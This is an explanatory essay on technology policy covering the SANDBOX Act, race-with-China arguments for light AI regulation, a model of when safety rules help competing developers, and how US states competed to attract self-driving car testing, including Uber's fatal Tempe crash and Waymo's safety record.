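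Cruz told the hearing that the sandbox was "NOT a free pass". Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages, and companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. These conditions limit how much the bill could speed up deployment. A waiver removes fines but not lawsuits. With a 5% chance of an accident, it would change the decision of the builder in the earlier example only if fines made up more than a third of the loss.

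The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, includes statements from Meta, the chip designer Arm, Dell, several trade groups, and free-market organizations such as Americans for Prosperity. Meta praised the proposal's "broad scope", and the Abundance Institute liked that it "flips the burden onto regulators". Microsoft said only that it appreciated Cruz's leadership and looked forward to working with the committee on the bill. The collection has no statement from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had embraced the light-touch approach.

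With that much support from industry, Cruz was ahead of the regulators but not of the builders. He hasn't got far ahead of his colleagues either, since the bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. The idea has also appeared in a cryptocurrency bill, and PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that 78 civil rights, labor and consumer groups had asked senators to remove that bill's "AI Innovation Labs." In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called Cruz's bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation."

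Cruz's main evidence that light regulation helps a country win a technology race is the early internet. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that President Clinton and Congress chose light regulation in the 1990s, while Europe adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" approach. He says the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger because of technology and shale.

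Cruz also credits shale oil and gas, which did not result from internet policy, so by his own account the rules explain only part of the gap. The American population has also grown faster, and comparisons in dollars change with the exchange rate. "Prior approval" is also a poor description of European internet law, because the European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce told member states not to require prior authorization for online services. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mostly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. She accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on small firms.

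### What legislators respond to

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on how lawmakers react to such arguments. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Some messages emphasized technological competition and others emphasized ethics. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

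The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registration and attendance at a webinar for legislators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports in its abstract that, compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The article treats the two as equally effective. The competitive and ethical frames also did equally well, among legislators of both parties. Better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed AI laws.

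So a story about China attracted attention, but no more than a story about a wrongful arrest. The experiment is a limited test of framing AI as a race between countries, because it measured interest in a webinar, which is a much smaller commitment than a vote, and because state legislators have little responsibility for foreign policy. It also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few voters were thinking about AI. Members of Congress in 2026 might respond differently.

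Lawmakers' votes suggest that the argument from competition often isn't enough to persuade them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* summarized a moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025, which offered states a share of $500 million for AI deployment if they stopped enforcing their own rules. The summary warned that unless Congress acted soon, America risked "ceding its dominance" to China. The Senate still rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. In 2026, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

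### When a rule helps in a race

Abiri also cites a mathematical model from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues. Developers in the model race for a large prize. They can either pay for safety precautions or skip them and advance faster, but skipping them risks a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose carelessness doubles a developer's speed, the prize is large and near, and the cost of precautions is small compared with the prize. Let p be the chance that carelessness leads to a ruinous setback. Two careful developers each expect half the prize. Two careless ones finish in half the time, so per unit of time each expects 2(1 − p) times as much. Carelessness is better for the pair if 2(1 − p) > 1, that is, if p is below 50%.

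Each developer's own choice has a different threshold, because a careless developer beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, a total of 1/2. A careless developer gets 2(1 − p) against a careful rival and half of that against a careless one, a total of 3(1 − p). Carelessness is the better choice for the developer if 3(1 − p) > 1/2, or p is below about 83%.

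| Chance of a ruinous setback | Without a rule, developers | A rule requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | skip precautions, and do better for it | makes them worse off |
| 50% to 83% | skip precautions, and do worse for it | makes them better off |
| Above 83% | take precautions anyway | changes little |

A rule therefore helps only in the middle range. Han and colleagues found that when the prize is far off, developers are under some conditions too cautious, like the waiting builder in the earlier example, and society gains by encouraging risk. To avoid overregulation, they later proposed voluntary safety agreements, with penalties for developers who sign and then break them.

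The model also shows why officials fear acting alone. A country that adopts a rule when its rival doesn't is in the position of the careful developer facing a careless one, and gets nothing. But this result assumes that precautions slow development a great deal and that the winner takes everything, and the evidence for both assumptions is weak. If precautions slow development only a little, or the loser catches up within months, a country gives up much less by regulating alone. Abiri cites another model, by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, that compares regulatory strategies in five jurisdictions. In that model, minimal regulation never maximized consumer welfare, and strict rules became the best choice when foreign competition was high.

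### Why the frame moves officials more than engineers

Politicians normally get little blame for delay. If a legislature waits two years to allow a product, the people it would have helped seldom know who they are. But when the technology is described as a race between countries, delay seems to harm the whole nation, and whoever supported the rule can be blamed. Because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, as Weaver argued, being accused of losing to China would hurt an official more than credit for winning would help. Opponents can make that accusation long before anyone knows who has won, but they can't blame an official for an accident until one happens.

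In the earlier model, suppose that backing deployment also spares the lawmaker blame for falling behind, worth 2. The lawmaker's gain rises from 3 to 5, and the highest accident risk the lawmaker will accept rises from 30% to 50%. The builder's limit stays at 3.3% as long as foreign companies don't compete for its customers, because it loses no profit to them. The public's limit should rise only if falling behind would hurt people. If that harm were 20, the limit would rise from 7.5% to 10%. The lawmaker's limit rises even if there is no race, as long as voters believe there is one.

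An autonomous drone's failure rate in tests does not depend on whether a Chinese laboratory is testing one too. Engineers do feel competition, but mostly from companies that might take their customers or staff, and they are usually the ones who have to explain a failure. The SANDBOX Act would put agency officials in a position more like the legislator's. Officials would have to write down their reasons for delaying a product they doubted, but they could let the deadline pass without writing anything.

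This explanation is an inference from the incentives. The email experiment does not confirm it, because emails that stressed competition did no better than emails that stressed ethics.

### Builders make the same argument

Lawmakers may have learned the competition argument from the companies. AI companies advised the administration on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, four months before the White House published it and six months before Cruz introduced his bill. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing had already included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

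Cruz was making the competition argument before the 2025 submissions. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity, Global Competitiveness*, from the Biden years, he compared American and European growth and warned of losing the edge over China. Companies and legislators had each used the argument for years, and each could cite the other as support.

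A builder can agree that there is a race without supporting looser rules. Anthropic's submission endorsed American "dominance" and warned that a shortage of energy might drive developers overseas, but it also asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system. At the May 2025 hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei shared Hegseth's view of the race but still refused the department's terms.

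## American states competing for self-driving cars

Few AI companies could easily move abroad, but a company that tests cars can move between American states in days. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was running in San Francisco without a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Regulatory competition, in which governments set rules partly to attract firms from one another, also shaped the states' bids for drone test sites. Theorists disagree about whether such competition makes rules looser or stricter.

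### Three theories of competition between governments

The economist Charles Tiebout thought that competition among towns could give people the public services they want. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), he imagined a family moving to a town with good schools and a golfer choosing one with a municipal course. By moving, they reveal what they want from government, which they might otherwise understate to keep their taxes down. He assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from, and don't depend on a local job. He also assumed that one town's services neither help nor harm people in another.

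When states compete for self-driving cars, companies move rather than residents, since few people choose a home based on vehicle rules. Tiebout's theory predicts that states' vehicle rules will continue to differ, with nervous residents living in strict states and enthusiasts in loose ones, but Tiebout himself said his argument applies less to states than to towns.

A more pessimistic theory comes from company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs how its managers treat its shareholders. States collect fees from the companies they attract. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis described their competition for charters as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware had won this "race for the bottom" by favoring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, another law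 professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies if the state's law let managers cheat them, so managers would have a reason to incorporate elsewhere.

Winter's reply works only if the people at risk can refuse the deal, as shareholders can by selling their stock. Pedestrians have no similar way to refuse when a company tests its software on the streets they cross. The charter theory therefore predicts that states competing for self-driving cars will drop one condition after another, and that test cars will gather where the rules are loosest.

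The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for competition that raises standards rather than lowers them. Ma and Woods (2022) explain in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* that Congress let California set stricter emission limits than other states in the 1970s. Carmakers didn't want to give up such a large market or build separate cars for it, so they built to California's standard. German manufacturers, who sold many cars in California, pressed for similar rules in Europe.

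Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries tend to have stricter emission standards if they export cars and parts to countries with strict ones. Strict rules at home spare exporters from making two versions of a product and can handicap local rivals who lack the technology. The effect seems weaker for rules that don't govern products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what states' industries spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California."

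Both of the last two theories apply to self-driving cars. A company can test a car in Arizona that it intends to run in Los Angeles, so testing should go where the rules are loosest. But a company can carry paying passengers only where the passengers are, so a state with millions of potential customers can impose conditions and still expect the service to come.

### Florida's big idea

Jeff Brandes, a Republican from St. Petersburg, won a seat in the Florida House in 2010. He believed that every area of public policy had "one big idea," and he looked for his in TED Talks, a series of short online lectures. Scribner's *How Florida Hit the Gas on Self-Driving Car Development* reports that he repeatedly watched a talk by Sebastian Thrun, who then led Google's self-driving car project. When Brandes proposed a bill on self-driving cars, his legislative aide told him that people would "laugh you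 out of the room." Brandes hired a new aide, and he had to call in a favor to find a sponsor in the state Senate.

Brandes's search resembles the credit claiming that Mayhew described, since a new member needs a subject that voters will connect with him. But the builders were involved even at this stage. His idea came from a Google engineer's lecture, and Google twice brought cars to Florida for legislators to ride in.

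Florida's legislature unanimously passed its first bill on self-driving cars in 2012. It let anyone with a driver's license operate an autonomous vehicle for testing, and required companies to show proof of $5 million in insurance before testing. Sherman (2016), in *In Florida, no permit needed for driverless cars, Florida senator says*, found that only one company had ever filed that proof.

In 2016 the legislature, again unanimously, removed most of these conditions. Brandes, by then a state senator, told Wittenberg in *States race to let autonomous cars drive alone* (2016) that he had deleted most of the 2012 law "because the industry had moved beyond that." He said automakers such as Audi and technology companies such as Google had given input. The new law dropped the insurance rule, allowed ordinary use as well as testing, and no longer required a human in the car. Under Florida Statutes'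 *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016), whoever switches on the system counts as the operator, "regardless of whether the person is physically present in the vehicle." The car still had to alert a remote operator if its technology failed, and to be able to stop itself.

The law was partly meant to attract companies. After riding in a driverless Audi in 2014, with an Audi engineer behind the wheel, Governor Rick Scott said he hoped everyone working on the technology would bring their research to Florida. Florida Trend's *Autonomous vehicles in Florida* reported that most basic research nevertheless remained near the companies' headquarters in California and Michigan. Legislators took little political risk in supporting the bill, because the article found no organized opposition to the cars apart from a 2012 attack ad against Brandes suggesting that testing endangered pedestrians.

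On December 22, 2016, after California stopped Uber's tests, Brandes wrote to the company on Twitter that "we in Florida welcome driverless cars – no permit required." Uber had no test cars in Florida. Its Florida spokesman told Sherman that the company wouldn't start bringing the technology there until the state legalized its ordinary ride-hailing business everywhere, because several counties and cities still restricted it. Brandes introduced an Uber-backed bill to do that the following spring. Uber was using his enthusiasm for driverless cars to get a law it wanted more, like the bargaining builder that acts reluctant so that it can win a concession.

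There is little evidence that anyone was running cars in Florida without a human inside when the 2016 law passed. By March 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *After Uber Crash, Florida Still Welcomes Free-Range Robot Cars*, Audi had tested partly automated systems there and Ford was preparing a delivery trial with people in the cars. The start-up Voyage was running a taxi service in The Villages, a large retirement community. Another start-up, Starsky Robotics, was testing a truck that a remote driver monitored by video.

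In 2019 the Florida legislature passed another law, by 37 to 0 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Florida Senate's *CS/HB 311 — Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the automated system counts as the operator, so a fully autonomous car needs no licensed human. The law also bars cities and counties from taxing the vehicles or adding their own requirements, which is preemption by a state rather than by Congress. Axios' *Nothing but sunshine for AVs in Florida* lists $1 million in insurance as the main remaining condition. Brandes argued that an insurer's willingness to cover a car should be the "Good Housekeeping seal of approval" on its safety.

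Unlike legislators, insurers have money at stake. They can also charge careless companies more, which a law that treats every company alike can't do. But they need crash data to set sensible prices, and in 2018 Florida didn't require companies to report accidents. William Cotterall of the Florida Justice Association, a trial lawyers' group, told The Washington Times (2019) that the software would fail at some point and that "right now Florida is the testing ground."

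In late 2019, Axios listed four companies developing self-driving vehicles in Florida: Argo AI, which was working with Ford, Voyage, Starsky, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. Argo and Ford expected to launch a commercial service in 2021. Lyft passengers in Miami could ride in Argo's cars from December of that year, with safety drivers on board, but Argo shut down in 2022. Starsky had closed in 2020, and the robotaxi company Cruise bought Voyage in 2021. Waymo, which had come to Florida to test its sensors in the rainy season, opened a driverless service to the public in Miami in January 2026, almost ten years after the law that allowed one.

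The model of unequal losses predicts this delay under a permissive law. The statute removed a legal risk, but it didn't improve the software or reduce what a company would lose in a crash.

### Which builders were ready

In January 2017, two weeks after Brandes's message to Uber, the head of Toyota's research institute, Gill Pratt, said at a Las Vegas technology show that nobody in the industry was close to "true Level 5 autonomy." SAE International, an engineering society, defines the levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. At Level 4, it does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

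Pratt's remark is consistent with Florida's law, which allowed Level 4 cars. In the same speech, he said several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 cars operating in specific places within a decade, and Waymo did so years early. So Toyota was advising people not to expect a car that could go anywhere, without suggesting that legislatures forbid more limited ones.

Google and Ford argued that removing the human driver was safer, because people who supervise a car that mostly drives itself get distracted and may react too slowly when it suddenly needs them. A law requiring a driver in every car would have blocked the design they preferred. Google had already put a driverless car on the road in 2015, when it sent a blind passenger alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel. Texas didn't pass a law on driverless cars until two years later, so the ride supports Bryant Walker Smith's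 point that many forms of automated driving may have been legal without a special statute.

Michael Morgan, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, thought companies wanted state laws on self-driving cars, because a court might find them negligent for running a technology that state law didn't mention. But Uber was testing in Pittsburgh even though Pennsylvania had no such law. The city's mayor, William Peduto, thought companies looked for clear rules and experienced officials, and Pittsburgh had years of experience with test cars from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute.

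The 2016 evidence suggests that Brandes wanted to move faster than Uber and Toyota, but at about the same pace as Google. Audi had also helped him, though its cars still had engineers behind the wheel. Florida is therefore an example of lawmakers moving ahead of some builders while allying with others.

Michigan shows how such an alliance can shape a law. In September 2016 the state Senate unanimously passed a bill to allow cars without drivers. Its sponsor, Mike Kowall, told Wittenberg that automakers said they were close to testing without humans, and "we are going to follow their lead." But the bill covered only cars from a "motor vehicle manufacturer," which it defined as a company that had already distributed vehicles and done research in Michigan. Detroit's companies met that definition. Google was probably further along than they were, but John Krafcik, who led its project, wrote to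 lawmakers that the bill could exclude it.

The companies also had doubts about the competition between states. Google and General Motors wanted federal guidance, because cars cross state lines and differing state rules make that harder. A General Motors vice president told senators that "we absolutely want" the federal safety agency to issue guidance. State legislators invited the companies to their states, but the companies would have preferred a single rule that made the choice of state less important.

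### Arizona and the death in Tempe

In August 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. This was quicker than passing a statute because it didn't need a vote in the legislature, but the next governor could cancel the order just as quickly.

When Uber pulled its self-driving cars out of San Francisco, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey said his state welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads." California had only asked Uber to get the permit that about 20 other companies already held, including Google, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz. Permit holders had to put up a $5 million bond and report crashes and "disengagements," times when a human took over from the software. Uber argued that it needed no permit because a person was monitoring each car. Arizona's offer therefore appealed most to the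 company least willing to accept fairly light rules. Such competition may bring a state more testing, but it also tends to attract the companies that care most about avoiding oversight.

Arizona also attracted careful companies. Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017. Ducey's second order, issued on March 1, 2018, explicitly allowed this if the company certified that the car met certain conditions, so in this case the governor acted after the company. By then, according to the governor's office, Arizona had more than 600 autonomous vehicles on its roads, compared with about 365 in California. Grayson Brulte, a consultant, told Insurance Journal that companies were leaving strict states because they preferred to perfect their technology away from public scrutiny. The counts fit the charter theory's prediction about testing, although the Arizona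 figure came from the governor's office, which wanted credit for the growth.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode, with a safety driver behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she had been heading. Its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

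The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. According to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development*, the NTSB also found that Arizona's relaxed permitting process had contributed.

California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, since they allowed tests with one safety driver. But they would have given officials a warning, because they required companies to report how often humans had to intervene, which Arizona did not. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber had been struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles to California the year before. The companies didn't count interventions in exactly the same way, but a gap that large would have been hard to miss.

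Uber halted its tests after the crash. Toyota and the start-up NuTonomy paused theirs too, although neither was involved. Brandes told Insurance Journal that same month, "I don't think this changes anything for the state of Florida." He pointed out that the car had a safety driver, which is a reasonable objection to treating the crash as a failure of driverless cars. The pauses are modest evidence that builders had become more cautious than a lawmaker, because Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers, and officials in Boston had asked NuTonomy to stop.

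Ducey suspended Uber's testing on March 26, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to make public safety the top priority. Uber had already stopped testing, so the order had little practical effect, but it distanced the governor from a company he had invited. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Ducey won re-election eight months after the crash, by about 14 percentage points. One election can't show how much voters blamed him, since Arizonans were also voting on schools, taxes and immigration, but the result is at least consistent with a small *a*, the share of the blame that a politician bears in the model. Uber lost far more, giving up its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020.

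### The bills in Congress

Congress considered a bill that would have allowed far more exemptions from safety standards than the builders could use at the time. Federal safety standards assume that a car has a human driver and therefore controls such as a steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can exempt a manufacturer from a standard for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised that limit to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. Automakers had asked for a higher limit. The bill stalled in the Senate.

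For many years, the builders didn't need most of the exemptions that the higher limit would have allowed. Waymo needed none because it put its system into ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that the first commercial exemption for a driverless car went to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in July 2026, almost nine years after the House voted on the higher limit. Supporters of that limit could reply that it might have persuaded companies to design cars without steering wheels sooner, because 2,500 a year is too few to pay for a factory.

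The current version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. It would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case," a documented argument that their system is safe enough, and would stop states from setting their own rules for vehicles covered by one. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that manufacturers could certify these safety cases themselves. The bill advanced in February by 12 votes to 11. Its Democratic co-author, Debbie Dingell of Michigan, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, although she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

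By 2026 the industry was pushing at least as hard as its allies in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pressed for the bill while unions resisted it. Tesla and Honda praised the bill in statements to Fox News. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group with more than 20 members, had published its own federal policy framework in January 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *AVIA Publishes Federal Policy Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the framework was meant to speed up deployment and keep the United States in the lead. In *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), Farrah, the association's chief executive, asked senators to include a comprehensive federal policy in that year's highway bill.

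The industry would accept a new federal requirement, the safety case, along with freedom from state rules, which companies have found more troublesome. A safety case is more demanding than Florida's requirement of $1 million of insurance.

Others thought the requirement was too weak. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told the House that companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely. Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent truckers, wrote in a letter reported by The Trucker that the bill would allow driverless 80,000-pound trucks based on "unverified assertions." His members also have jobs to protect, but his reading of the bill could still be right.

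The House transportation committee has proposed firmer rules for trucks in a highway bill, described in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the article's title, the committee had only sent the bill to the full House, by a vote of 62 to 2. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. A human would have to ride along with hazardous cargo or a busload of children. Remote drivers would need commercial licenses and have to work in the United States.

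In the same month that Zoox got its exemption, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also preparing new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

### Did the loosest states get the cars first?

Florida was the first state to allow cars to drive without a human inside. The table compares the year each of five states clearly allowed them with the year a driverless service opened to the public there. The mileage is from Waymo.

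| State | Year allowed | First public driverless service | Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2016 | Miami, 2026 | None listed |
| Texas | 2017 | Austin, 2024 | 21.1 million |
| Georgia | 2017 | Atlanta, 2025 | 8.6 million |
| Arizona | 2018 | Phoenix, 2020 | 92.1 million |
| California | 2018 | San Francisco, 2022 | 149.5 million |

Most of the states that acted earliest were among the last to get the service. California kept its permits, reporting rules and separate approval for charging passengers, yet it has 55% of Waymo's driverless miles. Its size and wealth presumably mattered more than its rules, as the California effect would suggest. Waymo is also based there, so its engineers could see problems firsthand without traveling.

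Looser rules probably helped Arizona. Phoenix had a public driverless service two years before San Francisco. In 2019 Arizona let Waymo charge passengers, while California still hadn't issued any of the special permits that self-driving companies needed to do so. But Phoenix also has wide streets and little rain, and Florida had equally permissive laws and much worse weather. The evidence suggests that permissive laws determine where companies go among places that already suit the technology, but do little to attract them to other places.

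States also have not kept loosening their rules, contrary to the charter theory. Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* reports that legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles in 2025, many of them about insurance, permits and testing. Arizona was among the states that passed one. Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill that would have required a human driver in automated commercial vehicles. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use.

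Whether Brandes and Ducey were right to hurry depends partly on how safe the cars turned out to be. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77. By that estimate, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or about 841 fewer in total. They had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

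The company produced these figures itself, but it takes the crashes from federally required reports and publishes the list so others can check it. It also, debatably, raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

In its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

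Road deaths are too rare for limited testing to show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a death would be about e^(−n), which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 3. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars were safer. A RAND study cited by The Regulatory Review estimated that road testing alone would take more than 500 years at the rates of the time. In 2016, neither Brandes nor the companies advising him could have known from road tests how often the cars would kill people.

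Waymo's safety record doesn't apply to other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety couldn't calculate their crash rates. Florida's 2016 law gave the same permission to Waymo and to Uber, whose car killed a pedestrian in Arizona less than two years later.

It is also unclear how safe Waymo is on freeways, because the human benchmark for its cars excludes them. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues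 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one had no fix yet.

Waymo responded to California's order by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide. It may have done so out of its own caution, since it had already paused them once that year. Passengers in Phoenix and Miami lost their freeway rides too, although neither Arizona nor Florida had ordered a pause.

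## What voters, donors and local industries reward

Few voters had asked Florida or Arizona to welcome self-driving cars, and the gap between public opinion and official enthusiasm is wider for AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63% saying too fast and 2% too slowly. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development even when the question mentioned China. Given these polls, it is puzzling that some lawmakers still press for speed.

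Part of the puzzle arises because polls ask about AI in general, while bills deal with particular products. A voter can dislike the pace of AI and still want a driverless taxi. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a story on the September poll, reported that about half of adults called promoting innovation a highly important goal for the government, but about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The rest of the explanation therefore has to come from how opinions turn into votes and money.

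### Why a worried majority can lose

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a state gives one company a $100 million tax break that costs five million households $20 each. The company will hire lobbyists. No household would give up an afternoon to save $20, and each would save it anyway if others defeated the tax break.

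The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea by asking separately who gains from a policy and who bears its burdens. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many, a little each | Client politics | A sales tax exemption for data centers |
| Many, a little each | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety tests that a handful of AI developers must pay for |
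| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | A rule on driverless trucks that divides freight companies and drivers |
| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian politics | A general tax that pays for clearer road markings |

Laws that speed up a technology often benefit a few people, while everyone else bears a small risk of an accident or a small cost in taxes. The builder, its investors and a few local businesses notice the bill and remember who voted for it, but most other people never hear about the vote.

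Voters who do hear about it also need an opponent who would act differently. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue. A worried voter who distrusts both parties on AI will probably choose between them on something else. In July 2026, candidates were still not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

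Wilson thought a large group that shares a scattered cost sometimes wins when a politician or activist makes that cost vivid, which is why he called the second row "entrepreneurial". In 2026, candidates used electric bills to do this.

### Credit for trying

The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky studied why governments pay companies to move in even though economists doubt the payments do much. In *Incentives to Pander* (2018), they argue that the payments work well for politicians even when they work badly for the public. A governor can't control where a company builds its factory but can decide whether the state makes an offer. Making one lets the governor claim credit if the company comes and show that they tried if it goes elsewhere.

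In survey experiments, Jensen and Malesky described a company choosing where to invest, and varied whether the governor had offered it incentives and whether it came. Respondents judged a governor who had made an offer more favorably, even when the company chose another state. This means that a politician can gain from courting a technology that never arrives. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters in 2017, it received 238, so nearly all the mayors and governors who bid could expect to lose.

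Survey answers about an imaginary governor are weak evidence of how people vote, partly because respondents don't see a rival's advertisements about the cost. So Jensen and Malesky also compared real cities. Those with elected mayors tended to give companies larger incentives, with less oversight, than those run by appointed managers. Cities choose their form of government for many reasons, so the comparison can't prove that elections cause the difference, but it is consistent with the survey results.

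A permissive law serves its sponsor even better than a tax break because it costs the treasury nothing. Brandes could advertise Florida's law for years before any public driverless service opened there.

### What the incentives deliver

In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), the economists Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar found that the average subsidy negotiated with a single firm was worth $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or almost $119,000 a job. They compared the places that won these firms with the runners-up. Employment in the firm's own industry rose by about 1,500 in the winning places, so the jobs usually did arrive. But they found no strong evidence that the deals raised growth in the wider local economy, which is the usual argument for spending public money on them.

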